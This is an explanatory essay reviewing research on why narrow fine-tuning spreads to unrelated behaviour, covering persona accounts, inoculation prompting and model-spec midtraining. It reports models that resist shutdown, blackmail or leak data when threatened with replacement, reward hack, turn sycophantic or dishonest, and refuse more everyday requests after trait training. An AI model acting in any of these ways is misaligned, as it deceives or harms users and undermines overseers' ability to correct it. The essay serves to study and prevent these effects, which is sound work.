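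Checking the examples by eye offers limited protection. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for ordinary-looking datasets that cause any of eight unrelated behaviours, such as threatening users or resisting shutdown. The search found 6,575, each with about 150 examples. When machine-learning researchers were shown a selection of the datasets and asked which behaviour each would cause, they were right 63% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, because many datasets caused several of the behaviours. A frontier language model was right 86% of the time.

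These datasets came from a deliberate search, so we can't infer from them how often ordinary data has such effects. Many of the effects were modest, and some did not recur when the researchers trained on the same data again. Drift may also explain part of the result. Two-thirds of the datasets in the human study increased resistance to shutdown. Ye and colleagues attribute this to fine-tuned models engaging with questions that the original model had met with disclaimers or stock refusals. Still, a reviewer who reads some of the 500 leaflet answers and finds nothing wrong learns little about what else the training will change.

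According to Ye and colleagues, training data meant to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills also made it more dishonest, and this was discovered only after release. Anthropic left that data out of the next version, Opus 4.8, which may have weakened its business skills. In a test reported in Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8, each model ran a simulated vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500. At the highest effort setting, Opus 4.7 finished with $10,937 and Opus 4.8 with $2,992. The two versions differ in other ways, so the missing data may explain only part of that gap.

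## Why does a narrow lesson change unrelated behaviour?

There is no obvious connection between business skills and dishonesty, or between insecure code and advice to hire a hitman. Researchers explain such links in two main ways. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) calls these explanations the inference account and the accumulation account.

On the inference account, training examples are evidence about the kind of speaker who produced them. A language model represents the speaker whose words it is writing and uses that representation on every prompt. If the examples look like the work of a careless or malicious speaker, training shifts the representation toward that kind of speaker, and the model's answers on every subject change too.

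On the accumulation account, training changes whichever weights improve performance on the examples. Some of those weights also affect unrelated behaviour, and the side effects build up over many training steps. This explanation need not refer to the speaker.

Suppose the leaflet revision made the assistant less willing to accept shutdown. On the inference account, the cause would be that the 500 answers sound like someone with little patience for rules. On the accumulation account, it might be that some of the weights behind medical warnings also contribute to deference towards operators. The two accounts lead to different predictions.

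| Question | Inference account | Accumulation account |
|---|---|---|
| When does the link between topics arise? | Before fine-tuning | During fine-tuning |
| What if the model can't use its representation of the speaker during training? | The spread stops | The spread continues by other routes |
| What if the same amount of bad data covers more topics? | More spread, because the speaker looks bad in general | Less spread, because the data pushes in several directions |

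Timing is the weakest of these tests, since weights that serve two behaviours at once could also exist before fine-tuning.

### The Assistant as a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, set out a detailed version of the inference account. To predict text well, a model has to represent the beliefs, goals and manners of the people and fictional characters in it. They call these simulated characters personas. Post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished product behaves. To predict the effect of training on answer y to prompt x, they ask, "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" Training should make the Assistant more like that character.

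Someone who silently puts security flaws into a stranger's code is unlikely to be a conscientious helper, so training on such code should make the Assistant worse in general. Writing the same code is poor evidence of malice if the user wanted it for teaching, and Betley and colleagues found no broad misalignment after training on examples of that kind. Suppose a business wants an assistant to keep its system prompt private. According to Marks and colleagues' theory, training the assistant to say it doesn't know the prompt should make it more willing to lie elsewhere, while training it to say it can't share the prompt should not.

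If training worked like a strict calculation of probabilities, weak evidence about the speaker could become strong over many examples. Suppose each leaflet answer is only 2% more likely to come from a dismissive speaker than from a respectful one. Over 500 independent examples, the odds that the speaker is dismissive would grow by a factor of 1.02⁵⁰⁰, or about 20,000. This figure greatly overstates the effect, because real training does not work this way and 500 answers that one model wrote to follow one principle are far from independent. Still, a reviewer could find nothing wrong with any single answer and miss the evidence about the speaker in the full set.

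Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their theory is. For example, some near-gibberish strings can get a model to comply with harmful requests, though it's hard to imagine a character who would be persuaded by them. The researchers attribute this to faults in the underlying model that disrupt its portrayal of the Assistant. They may be right, but a theory that can blame a fault for any uncharacteristic behaviour is hard to refute from behaviour alone.

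*Story Imprinting* (2026) describes a result that fits a strict inference account less well. After fine-tuning only on third-person stories about human characters, a model's Assistant took on traits from characters it resembled. The stories provided no direct evidence about the Assistant, so a careful reasoner would have had little reason to change its view of the Assistant. A better explanation is that the model represents people and the Assistant in overlapping ways, so a change to one affects the other. This explanation is close to the accumulation account.

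### Persona features in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) searched GPT-4o's activations for the cause of the spread. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Each feature is a direction in the space of activations, and researchers can often work out what it represents from the texts that activate it most.

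The team trained the autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text because they expected the important representations to form during pretraining. They then gave 44 test questions to the original model and to versions fine-tuned on insecure code or bad advice, and ranked 2.1 million features by how much more active each was in the fine-tuned versions. They tested the top 1,000 by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations while the model answers, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. Adding any of the ten made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned.

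The most powerful of these features was most active in pretraining text on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Steering with it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. Its activity separated all the misaligned models they examined from all the aligned ones. Several of the other nine features related to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

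The researchers suggest that a persona who gives bad advice makes the training answers more probable, so the model can easily fit them by strengthening that persona, which also brings out its other traits. Their reinforcement learning experiments make this more plausible. The models, versions of OpenAI's o3-mini, wrote their own answers and received only a score, which was higher for inaccurate answers, so they couldn't have picked up a personality from someone else's text. Many still became broadly misaligned, and their written reasoning sometimes mentioned other personas, such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy".

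Different features also led to different kinds of bad behaviour. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. Models trained on obviously wrong advice showed more activity in the sarcasm features and gave more absurd answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice. This is what we'd expect if the spread depends on which character the training examples suggest.

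But the match was only rough, because no fine-tuned model behaved exactly as any single feature would predict. Wang and colleagues also chose their features for their effect on misalignment, so their results don't show that personas cause milder kinds of spread, such as the rise in harmful compliance after cooperation training.

### Directions extracted before any harmful training

Nadaf looked for a persona structure without using any misaligned model. The experiment used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model that represents each word or word fragment with 5,120 activations per layer. The model first wrote an answer under a neutral instruction. Nadaf then ran that answer through the model twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the same speaker as carefully cautious. Because the answer was identical both times, any difference in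 its activations had to come from the description.

Nadaf collected these differences in four unrelated domains, including code and sports, and found the four directions that best captured them in each domain. Four directions define a subspace, a small part of the full space of activations. The domains' subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on average, where 1 means identical, while random subspaces would overlap by 4/5,120, or 0.00078. The model therefore represents a reckless speaker in much the same way whatever the topic.

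Most of the structure in these shared persona directions is something other than writing style. Style overlapped even more across domains (0.801), but the shared persona directions overlapped with the shared style directions by only 0.182.

Nadaf then tested whether the subspace causes misalignment. Each row of the table has its own control.

| Intervention | Result | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning | Misaligned answers fall from 27.7% to 0.0% | 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
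| Add the subspace to the activations of the untouched model | Misaligned answers rise with the dose, up to 45.4% | No misalignment with a random direction |
| Remove the subspace from the activations after harmful fine-tuning | Misalignment falls by 36% | Almost no change with a random subspace removed |
| Remove the subspace from the weight updates during harmful fine-tuning | 26.6% of answers misaligned | 26.7% with unrestricted updates |

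The second row shows that a structure already present in the model is enough to produce broad misalignment. This is less surprising than it looks, because adding a direction that stands for "reckless speaker" is much like telling the model to be reckless. The removal in the first row is better evidence about what happens in fine-tuning, but it also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so there may have been nothing left to spread. The random subspace was also an imperfect control. It had the same number of directions, but the model may use them much less.

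Other measurements suggest a shared structure. Three models fine-tuned separately on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice shifted their activations in nearly the same direction. The similarity between these shifts was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters.

The evidence on the effect of covering more topics is weaker. Nadaf held the total amount of bad data fixed and compared a model trained on four domains at once with one made by adding up four separately trained adapters. Training on all four at once raised the log-probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions by 12.6 units more than adding the adapters did, as the inference account predicts. But when Nadaf also counted the change in the probability of good answers, the difference became −9.2. The judge model scored 26.9% of answers as misaligned after training on four domains and an average of 15.4% after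 training on one, a difference that could be due to chance.

All of these results come from one model that had already been post-trained. It is unknown whether pretraining or post-training created the persona subspace.

### Blocked updates and shared components

The last row of the table is hard to explain with a simple persona account. In that experiment, Nadaf blocked any change to the trained weights that would write directly into the persona subspace. If fine-tuning caused misalignment by amplifying a persona, this should have reduced it, but the model became just as misaligned.

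A likely explanation is that a layer's output depends on its input as well as its weights, so changes elsewhere in the network can alter that input and increase activity in the persona subspace without changing the weights that write to it. Nadaf similarly concludes that misalignment acts through the persona subspace, while the weight changes that produce it lie in other directions. However, this experiment trained fewer kinds of weight matrix than the one that removed the subspace from the activations, so the two aren't perfectly comparable.

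In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) asked whether different harmful fine-tunes rely on the same parts of the network. They fine-tuned three copies of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, one each on harmful medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. In each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads, the units within each layer that bring in information from earlier words, by how far each head moved the activations towards those typical of misaligned answers. Three heads were in the top five for all three models.

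Replacing the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model's heads cut misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine, from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance, and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports. Replacing randomly chosen heads in the same layers had little or no effect.

Heads in the same place can do different things in different models, so Haseeb and Tahir also transplanted the output of the three shared heads from one model into another. On a scale where 1 means full restoration, the transplants restored between 0.59 (medical heads in the financial model) and 1.19 (sports heads in the medical model) of the heads' original effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers. The heads are therefore partly interchangeable, but the experiment used only nine prompts and doesn't show that the heads carry out identical computations.

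The shared heads don't show which account is right. All three models started from the same weights and learned to give similar kinds of reckless advice, so training might well have changed the same heads even if those heads had nothing to do with representing a speaker.

### Traits that come along with the reward

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how reinforcement learning can change a trait that the reward ignores. They use the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average level of a trait changes under natural selection. Let s be the amount of a trait in an answer, and let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. For traits that are visible in the answers, the change in the average level T is:

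ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

A trait therefore becomes more common if the answers that have it also tend to be the ones that training makes more probable.

For example, suppose half of the assistant's leaflet answers are plain and half are hedged, and 30% of the plain answers are brusque compared with 10% of the hedged ones, so 20% are brusque overall. If training raises the share of plain answers to 90%, the brusque share rises to 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 10% = 28%, although nobody rewarded brusqueness. The equation gives the same 8-point rise, with ω = 1.8 for plain answers and ω = 0.2 for hedged ones.

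Soubki and colleagues showed the effect with a small Qwen model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model was right. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, five of the nine runs produced a model that followed almost every wrong suggestion. This didn't happen when the suggestions were right 25% of the time or less. With four options, a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, so agreeing with it brought no extra reward.

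They propose hitchhiking as another possible cause of emergent misalignment, but their language-model experiments covered only arithmetic. The Price equation holds whatever causes the probabilities to change, so it is compatible with both accounts. It explains well why leaflet answers might become brusque, but to apply it to shutdown, we would need to know why training on leaflets changed the probabilities of answers about shutdown, which is the original question. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

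### How questions overlap inside the model

Zhang and colleagues found more direct signs that spread depends on how a model represents the questions. They compared activations on the prompts alone, before and after harmful fine-tuning. The activations for training prompts and unrelated test prompts had shifted in similar directions. At the last word of the prompt, the shifts were more alike where the activations for the two kinds of prompt had overlapped more before training.

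The original model's activations for each question also explained between 20% and 50% of the variation across questions in how harmful the answers became after fine-tuning. This would be harder to explain if only the speaker's character mattered. But some questions give a bad character more opportunity to do harm than others, which could account for part of the result.

The same researchers could not find a learning-rate schedule that avoided the broad harm, a result compatible with both accounts. They acknowledge that all their runs may have settled on the same solution. According to Zhang and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that models become generally misaligned more easily than narrowly misaligned. That could be because changing one persona is simpler than learning a list of exceptions, or because many behaviours share weights.

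Some of the change in a model's probabilities has little to do with bad examples. Nadaf also trained a model on the same amount of harmless data covering four domains. This raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 115.2 units, nearly as much as the harmful mixture's 128.2. Yet the judge scored only 1.0% of the model's answers as misaligned, compared with 26.9% after the harmful mixture. Nadaf concludes that fine-tuning on bad data draws on a representation of the speaker, on top of a broad drift that the persona subspace doesn't explain. Most of the change in probabilities may therefore come from drift, and most of the misaligned answers from the persona.

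### The training method matters too

Hunter and colleagues found that the side effects of reinforcement learning were only a rough guide to those of fine-tuning. Spread therefore probably depends on more than the character that the training suggests. Otherwise, teaching the same trait in different ways should have similar side effects.

Hunter and colleagues' results with example answers in the prompt are also hard to explain with the persona selection model. On that account, examples should be evidence about the speaker whether the AI reads them in a prompt or trains on them, so the two methods should have similar side effects. They did in the base model, with a correlation of 0.67, but the correlation was only 0.16 in the assistant built from it. Hunter and colleagues call the persona selection model "directionally correct" but say that it doesn't explain the influence of the method.

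A defender of the persona account could reply that the two sets of training answers may have implied different characters, because most of the fine-tuning answers came from another company's model, while in reinforcement learning the model trained on its own answers. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning a fresh copy of the model on the answers that reinforcement learning rewarded. If the two methods still had different side effects, the implied character couldn't be the whole explanation.

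### What the two accounts imply for locality

According to the inference account, a change spreads to whatever fits the character that the training data implies. Reviewers of the leaflet revision should then ask what kind of person would write 500 answers like these, perhaps a pharmacist who respects customers or someone who finds caution tiresome. The reviewers could test the model for the traits that go with each, and the developer could redirect the spread by rewriting the answers to suggest a better character.

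But the revision might fail the locality test even if the model inferred the right character. Suppose that plain-spoken people in the model's training text also tend to be impatient. An assistant that became more plain-spoken might then become less patient too, because a persona's traits depend on which traits tended to occur together in that text. The loss of patience would fall outside the scope of the reason for the revision, since the fact that a dose is public doesn't justify impatience.

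According to the accumulation account, a change spreads to whichever behaviours happen to share weights or activations with the trained one. Reading the 500 answers would reveal little about this overlap, and rewriting them to suggest a kinder speaker might not limit the spread. The same answers could also have different side effects in the assistant's next version, so reviewers would have to retest many unrelated behaviours in each new version or measure the overlap inside it.

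The persona evidence is strongest for data that suggests a reckless or malicious speaker. The leaflet answers don't suggest anyone so extreme, so drift may cause a larger share of the side effects of training on them. Reviewers who tested only for the traits of a tactless pharmacist could miss that drift.

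## Do the reasons conveyed in training decide how far a change spreads?

The locality test evaluates a change by the reason for it. Fine-tuning has no such step and only adjusts the weights to make the training answers more probable. But the purpose the examples suggest can still affect how far a change spreads. The best-known evidence for this comes from a control in the insecure-code experiment.

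### The same code for a different purpose

Betley and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-4o on code with undisclosed security flaws, and another on the same code but with requests that asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. The second copy did not become broadly misaligned, so the code alone can't explain why misalignment spread in the first. The researchers suggest that the spread depends on the intention the assistant seems to have.

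Two referees interpreted this control differently in the journal's published *Peer Review File*. One took it as evidence that fine-tuning in effect strengthens the motives an answer implies. The other thought the teaching requests might just be strong cues, so the model links the flawed code to them and changes little elsewhere.

A later result gives the cue explanation some support. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching version gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the test questions imitated the training requests. If the model had learned only a harmless motive, it should have answered those questions safely too. But in GPT-4o the rate was only 0.3%.

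The teaching version's stated purpose kept the change from reaching other subjects, but within programming the change still went further than that purpose justified. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that models trained on the teaching version wrote insecure code on new tasks about as often as models trained on the undisclosed flaws. A teacher's need for flawed examples doesn't justify giving flawed code to someone who wants working software.

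The purpose made much less difference in a smaller model. Nadaf calculated the first change that each version of the data would make to the weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, then estimated how strongly that change would favour a misaligned answer over an aligned one on each of 75 questions unrelated to the training. The data with silent flaws pushed harder towards the misaligned answer on 69% of the questions. But the extra push was only about 7% of the push that the two versions shared, and on a common scale, harmless chat data pushed harder than either.

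After 375 training steps, the expected difference did not appear in the model's written answers, and if anything the order had reversed. A judge model scored 400 answers from each run and rated 1.8% to 5.2% as misaligned after training on the silent flaws, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the teaching version.

This doesn't contradict the GPT-4o result, because the silent flaws caused so little misalignment in the smaller model that there was little for a good purpose to prevent. But it means a developer can't count on a stated purpose to contain a change in every model. Both versions also shifted in a way that resembles drift, and it isn't obvious how a better reason in the training prompts would reduce that shift.

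### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting turns the idea behind the teaching control into a training method. Researchers edit the training prompts to include an instruction asking for the behaviour they don't want the model to learn. They fine-tune the model on the unchanged answers, then test or deploy it without the instruction. The instruction gives the unwanted behaviour a local explanation, because the model is doing what someone asked.

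To test this, Tan and colleagues rewrote answers to mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning on these answers teaches a model to use both Spanish and capitals, even in unrelated conversations. But when every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", GPT-4.1 still answered in English after training, often in capitals. When the prompts asked for capitals instead, it answered in Spanish without capitals.

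In a repeat with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the Spanish instruction led to capitalised English in 75% of test answers, and the capitals instruction led to ordinary Spanish in 96%. No training example had either form. The 75% fell to 35% when the researchers left "Be concise" out of the test prompt, so the separation between language and capitalisation was less reliable than it first appeared.

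The method also reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three sets of training examples: insecure code, low-stakes reward hacking and unpopular tastes in art and music. In each case, GPT-4.1 gave far fewer misaligned answers than after ordinary fine-tuning, but still learned the narrow habit in the examples. An instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code also worked, but a similar one that mentioned only writing code did not.

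Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the training answers less surprising. As a simplified example, suppose a model chooses between Spanish and English, and gives Spanish a probability p. Training on a Spanish answer raises the model's internal score for Spanish by an amount proportional to 1 − p. This factor is 0.99 if p is 1%, but only 0.05 if an instruction to speak Spanish has already raised p to 95%. The increase is then about a twentieth as large, so training puts little pressure on the model to speak Spanish in general.

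Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed the method independently and adopted the name "inoculation prompting" at Tan's suggestion. They tested it on four kinds of flawed training data. For each candidate instruction, they compared how strongly it drew out the bad behaviour before training with how well it prevented the model from learning that behaviour.

| Training data | Unwanted lesson | What the instruction asks for | Correlation |
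|---|---|---|---|
| Code that passes only the visible test | Reward hacking | Code that fails on other inputs | 0.57 |
| Restaurant reviews with skewed scores | Scoring reviews higher if they mention ambience | Higher scores for those reviews | 0.90 |
| Arithmetic in which the user is always right | Sycophancy | Treating the user's solution as correct | 0.57 |
| Persuasive but toxic Reddit replies | Harassment | A mean and disrespectful reply | 0.69 |

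The correlations fit the idea that an instruction has to account for the behaviour to prevent the model from learning it. The controls fit it too, since unrelated instructions, such as one to avoid a particular programming language, worked much worse. In a further test on a Qwen base model, every training answer was a reward hack, but two of the four inoculating instructions still produced a model that solved more problems correctly than the original. Wichers and colleagues suggest that the reward hacks also taught the model to follow instructions and write proper code.

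Small changes of wording can weaken the effect. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy, but the same instruction with "Respond" in place of "Behave" worked much less well. The developer also has to know which behaviour to ask for. In the leaflet revision, a developer who worried about contempt for caution could tell the model during training that it finds caution tiresome. But they wouldn't think to write an instruction about shutdown unless they already suspected that 500 answers about medicines might affect that too.

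Inoculation could also work against the revision itself. If the developer put "State public facts plainly to adults" in every training prompt and later removed it, the assistant might learn to state them plainly only when told to, much as GPT-4.1 failed to learn Spanish. It would then fail the first half of the locality condition. This might not happen, since the models trained on the teaching version kept writing insecure code without being asked. Inoculation also doesn't always erase the behavior it suppresses. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the behavior can return under prompts that resemble the instruction, particularly those that the model represents in a similar way.

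### Teaching the reason before the behaviour

A developer can also teach a model the reason for a behaviour before training it on any examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, did this with a model specification, a document that sets out how a model should behave and why. After pretraining, they trained the model on many synthetic documents discussing the specification, then fine-tuned it on examples of the behaviour.

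Their simplest experiment used preferences about cheese. They trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model on documents that attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable, accessible things, and another copy on documents that attributed the same preferences to a liking for American culture. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same statements of preference, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie.

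The first copy favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Since the fine-tuning examples were the same, the difference must have come from the documents. The cheese training also contributed, because copies trained only on the documents shifted less towards the stated value.

This is the clearest evidence that a conveyed reason can steer how a change spreads. The cheese examples fit both explanations, just as the 500 leaflet answers fit both respect for adults and contempt for caution. A developer could train the assistant on documents that give the intended reason and explain why it doesn't cover private addresses or children's questions about doses. The cheese experiment doesn't show whether the assistant would respect those limits, because it tested for new preferences mainly in areas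 that the taught values covered.

Li and colleagues also tested the method on more serious behaviour. In the test, a model working as a company's email agent learns that it may be replaced and has a chance to prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The specification discussed how fear of termination can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were ordinary single-question chats, with no email tools and no threat of replacement hidden in a long inbox.

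| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Chats with written reasoning, no documents | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then chats | 5% | 7% |

With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B also needed only about one-fortieth as many chats to reach a similar result. This advantage may shrink with enough data. On Qwen3-32B, chats with written reasoning eventually did about as well without the documents, though by then both methods scored so close to zero that the test could hardly distinguish them.

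### Answers that include their reasons

Section headings in a specification are only indirectly connected to the answers a model gives, so a developer may prefer to put the reasons in the answers themselves. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared answers with and without ethical reasoning. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on invented scenarios that resembled their tests, in which a model could advance its goal by committing blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

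Before this training, the model misbehaved in 22% of the tests. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant did not take the unethical option, but misconduct fell only to 15%. They then generated new answers using a system prompt that encouraged openness, respect for rules and careful thought, and removed the prompt before training. The new answers more often explained why the unethical option was wrong, and after training on them, misconduct fell to about 3%.

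In inoculation, the instruction stays in the training prompt, so it accounts for the behaviour and the model has less to learn. But here the researchers removed the instruction from the system prompt, so the model had to learn to produce the reasoning without being asked. A developer who wants the model to learn the leaflet reason should therefore put it in the assistant's answers, for example by having the assistant mention that the dose is printed on the box.

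Kutasov and colleagues also report the reverse of inoculation. When they put an instruction to be ruthless before well-behaved answers during training, misconduct fell further. The instruction made good conduct less likely, so each good answer presumably changed the weights more.

Training on a larger set of the reasoned answers, about 85 million tokens (words or pieces of words), reduced misconduct to about 1%. Training on the chats in which Claude advised users about their own ethical dilemmas achieved the same rate with only 3 million tokens, even though the chats looked much less like the tests. It also led to better results on a broader assessment of the model's conduct. Training on scenarios close to the tests had a less reliable effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often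 than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

The advice chats met the first half of the locality condition, since a reason not to blackmail an engineer is also a reason not to deceive a customer. A model that learned only to decline a familiar temptation has a habit that covers fewer cases than the reason for it does.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons. The added system prompt probably also made the answers more transparent and more deferential to people, and either could have reduced misconduct. In the advice chats, the most important step was having Claude check each answer against the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution and revise it. Without that step, misconduct was 19%. But the revision may have improved the advice as well as the explanation. A cleaner test would train one copy on the full answers and another on the same answers without the explanations.

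### When good conduct spreads

The most extensive evidence on well-meant changes comes from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) wrote realistic conversations to test 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and avoiding unnecessary risk. The conversations covered 12 fields, including health, law and engineering, and made up 5% of a model's reinforcement learning. The rest was standard training. A second model received only standard training, with the same amount of computing power.

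The model with trait training did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that the researchers had not used in training, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines. The evaluations covered deception, reward hacking, health advice and other conduct. Sixteen used data from real use of OpenAI's products, and the model did better on 14 of these, so artificial test questions can't account for all of the gains.

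Jagadeesh and colleagues tested how far the effect could spread by training another model with the 5% drawn entirely from health conversations. The model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. The table shows four of the results. The best possible score is 1.

| Evaluation | Standard training | With health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding reward hacks on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
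| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The last difference could be due to chance, but the other three were significant. The reward appears to have mattered more than the conversations. In a separate run on the same mixed-field conversations, the researchers rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. That model didn't improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the one rewarded for the traits improved on seven.

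The reasons for the rewarded behaviour weren't specific to health, so a change that starts with health advice and reaches computer code isn't necessarily a failure of locality. A patient who relies on an invented study can come to harm, and so can a customer who relies on software that only appears to pass its tests. If the reason for the training is that people need to be able to trust what the model tells them, it applies to both cases. On that reading, the transfer from health to reward hacking satisfies the first half of the locality condition.

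Some of the other changes are harder to justify in this way. The model trained on all 12 fields refused 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5% for the model with standard training. Unless those requests were risky, the extra refusals would be spillover, because a reason to be honest or careful doesn't support refusing them. The same model also solved 30.5% of the problems on a software engineering benchmark, up from 23.4%. Honesty and fairness are not reasons to become a better programmer, so under a strict test this welcome gain would also be spillover, unless the model did better because it cheated less or planned more carefully.

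Jagadeesh and colleagues can't settle the question from their results because they did not set out to test locality. They had no written scope for each trait, and the transfer from health surprised them at first. Most of their evaluations measured conduct that the traits ought to improve. These test well whether a change reaches the full scope of its reasons, but they don't test well whether it spreads beyond that scope. To test for such spread, reviewers would need prompts on which the traits give no reason to change, such as requests for recipes or harmless jokes.

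The researchers suggest that the evaluations may all reflect an underlying tendency towards honest conduct. If so, the training's broad effect has the same source as emergent misalignment, in which training strengthens a persona with bad traits. A shared tendency can extend the model's conduct to situations where a good reason for it applies, but also to situations where that reason doesn't apply. The trained model's extra caution in everyday chats may be a small example of the second effect.

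### The reason in the data and the reason learned

A reinforcement learning score doesn't show why an answer was good, so the model may not learn the reason the developer had in mind. Written reasons make this less likely but don't rule it out.

Tan and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to love owls, had it write lists of random numbers, and then fine-tuned a fresh copy on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from 10%. An inoculating instruction to love owls prevented the rise, as expected. An instruction to *hate* owls also prevented it, but one to love birds did not. The model seems to have responded to the word "owl" rather than to the attitude the instruction described.

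A model can also learn a reason without fully adopting it. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Anthropic's constitution and on stories in which AIs behaved well. In their best version, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. But the models gave different answers when asked about Claude's beliefs and about their own. They had learned facts about a character called Claude but did not always answer as that character.

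Explanations can make some misreadings less likely. Li and colleagues wrote three specifications around the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second added the values behind them, and the third replaced those explanations with more detailed rules, keeping the total length about the same. Some models trained on the bare rules reinterpreted their own safety policies to justify harmful actions. Qwen2.5-32B did this at a rate of 20% with the bare rules, 12% with the detailed rules and 2% with the explanations. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

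The reasons conveyed in training therefore influence the direction of a change more than its limits. The cheese documents determined which value the model took from ambiguous examples, and ethical explanations extended good conduct to unfamiliar situations. There is much less evidence that a stated reason keeps a change within the cases the reason covers. Presenting the insecure code as teaching material limited the damage in GPT-4o, but the model still wrote flawed code for people who had no use for it.

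For the leaflet revision, the developer should include the reason in the rewritten answers, not just in the record of why the assistant changed them. The original Constitutional AI method left the criticism out of the training data, so the model had to infer the reason from the answers. Even with the reason included, the assistant might learn that printed information is always safe to repeat, or that users dislike being refused. Either lesson would lead to the same answer as the intended one when an adult asks about painkillers, but to a different answer when the user has just mentioned planning an overdose or asks for a former partner's address.

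## What is different when the model revises itself?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose the lesson, and people or a different model wrote the training answers. A model that revises itself does much of this work itself. The leaflet assistant writes the reason for the change and the 500 new answers, and it may also judge which answers are good enough to train on. Its developer may then repeat the procedure on the revised model.

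A model can pick up traits from whoever wrote its training answers. An assistant that trains on its own answers avoids picking up another author's traits, but it also has no independent check, so a single bias can affect the criticism, the new answers and the choice among them.

### When a judge chooses the training data

In a five-week project in July 2026, a researcher measured how a value changes in such a loop. The researcher fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, to favour risky gambles or insecure code. In each round, each model wrote six candidate answers to every prompt. A judge compared each candidate with an alternative answer and kept the two that compared best, and the researcher fine-tuned the model on those. The researcher then measured the value again with a separate set of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1.

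Two measurements, spread and agreement, predict most of what happens next. Spread is the standard deviation of the value among the six candidates, and agreement is the correlation between the judge's preferences and the value. Their product predicts how far the average of the kept answers will differ from the average of all six. The formula needs no other multiplier because the best two of six typically lie about one standard deviation above the average.

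Suppose the assistant writes six leaflet answers with bluntness scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The average is 0.45 and the spread is 0.17. If the judge's preferences correlate with bluntness at 0.6, the forecast rise is 0.17 × 0.6, or about 0.10. Such a judge might keep the answers scoring 0.4 and 0.7, which average 0.55, as forecast. Training then moves the assistant's usual bluntness towards 0.55. The forecast would be no change if all six answers were equally blunt, or if the judge's preferences were unrelated to bluntness.

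In the experiment, the average of the kept answers predicted the model's next measured value with a mean error of 0.081, compared with 0.128 for assuming no change. Using only first-round measurements, the researcher also forecast the value at the end of each run with a mean error of 0.118, compared with 0.431 for assuming no change. The value moved mostly in the early rounds and then levelled off.

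One model had become almost as risk-seeking as the scale allowed, but this reversed when the researcher gave it a judge that always preferred the less risky answer. In another run, the candidate answers had become so alike that the value stopped changing. Adding answers from the original model restored the spread and let the judge move the value again. The researcher tried each of these changes only once.

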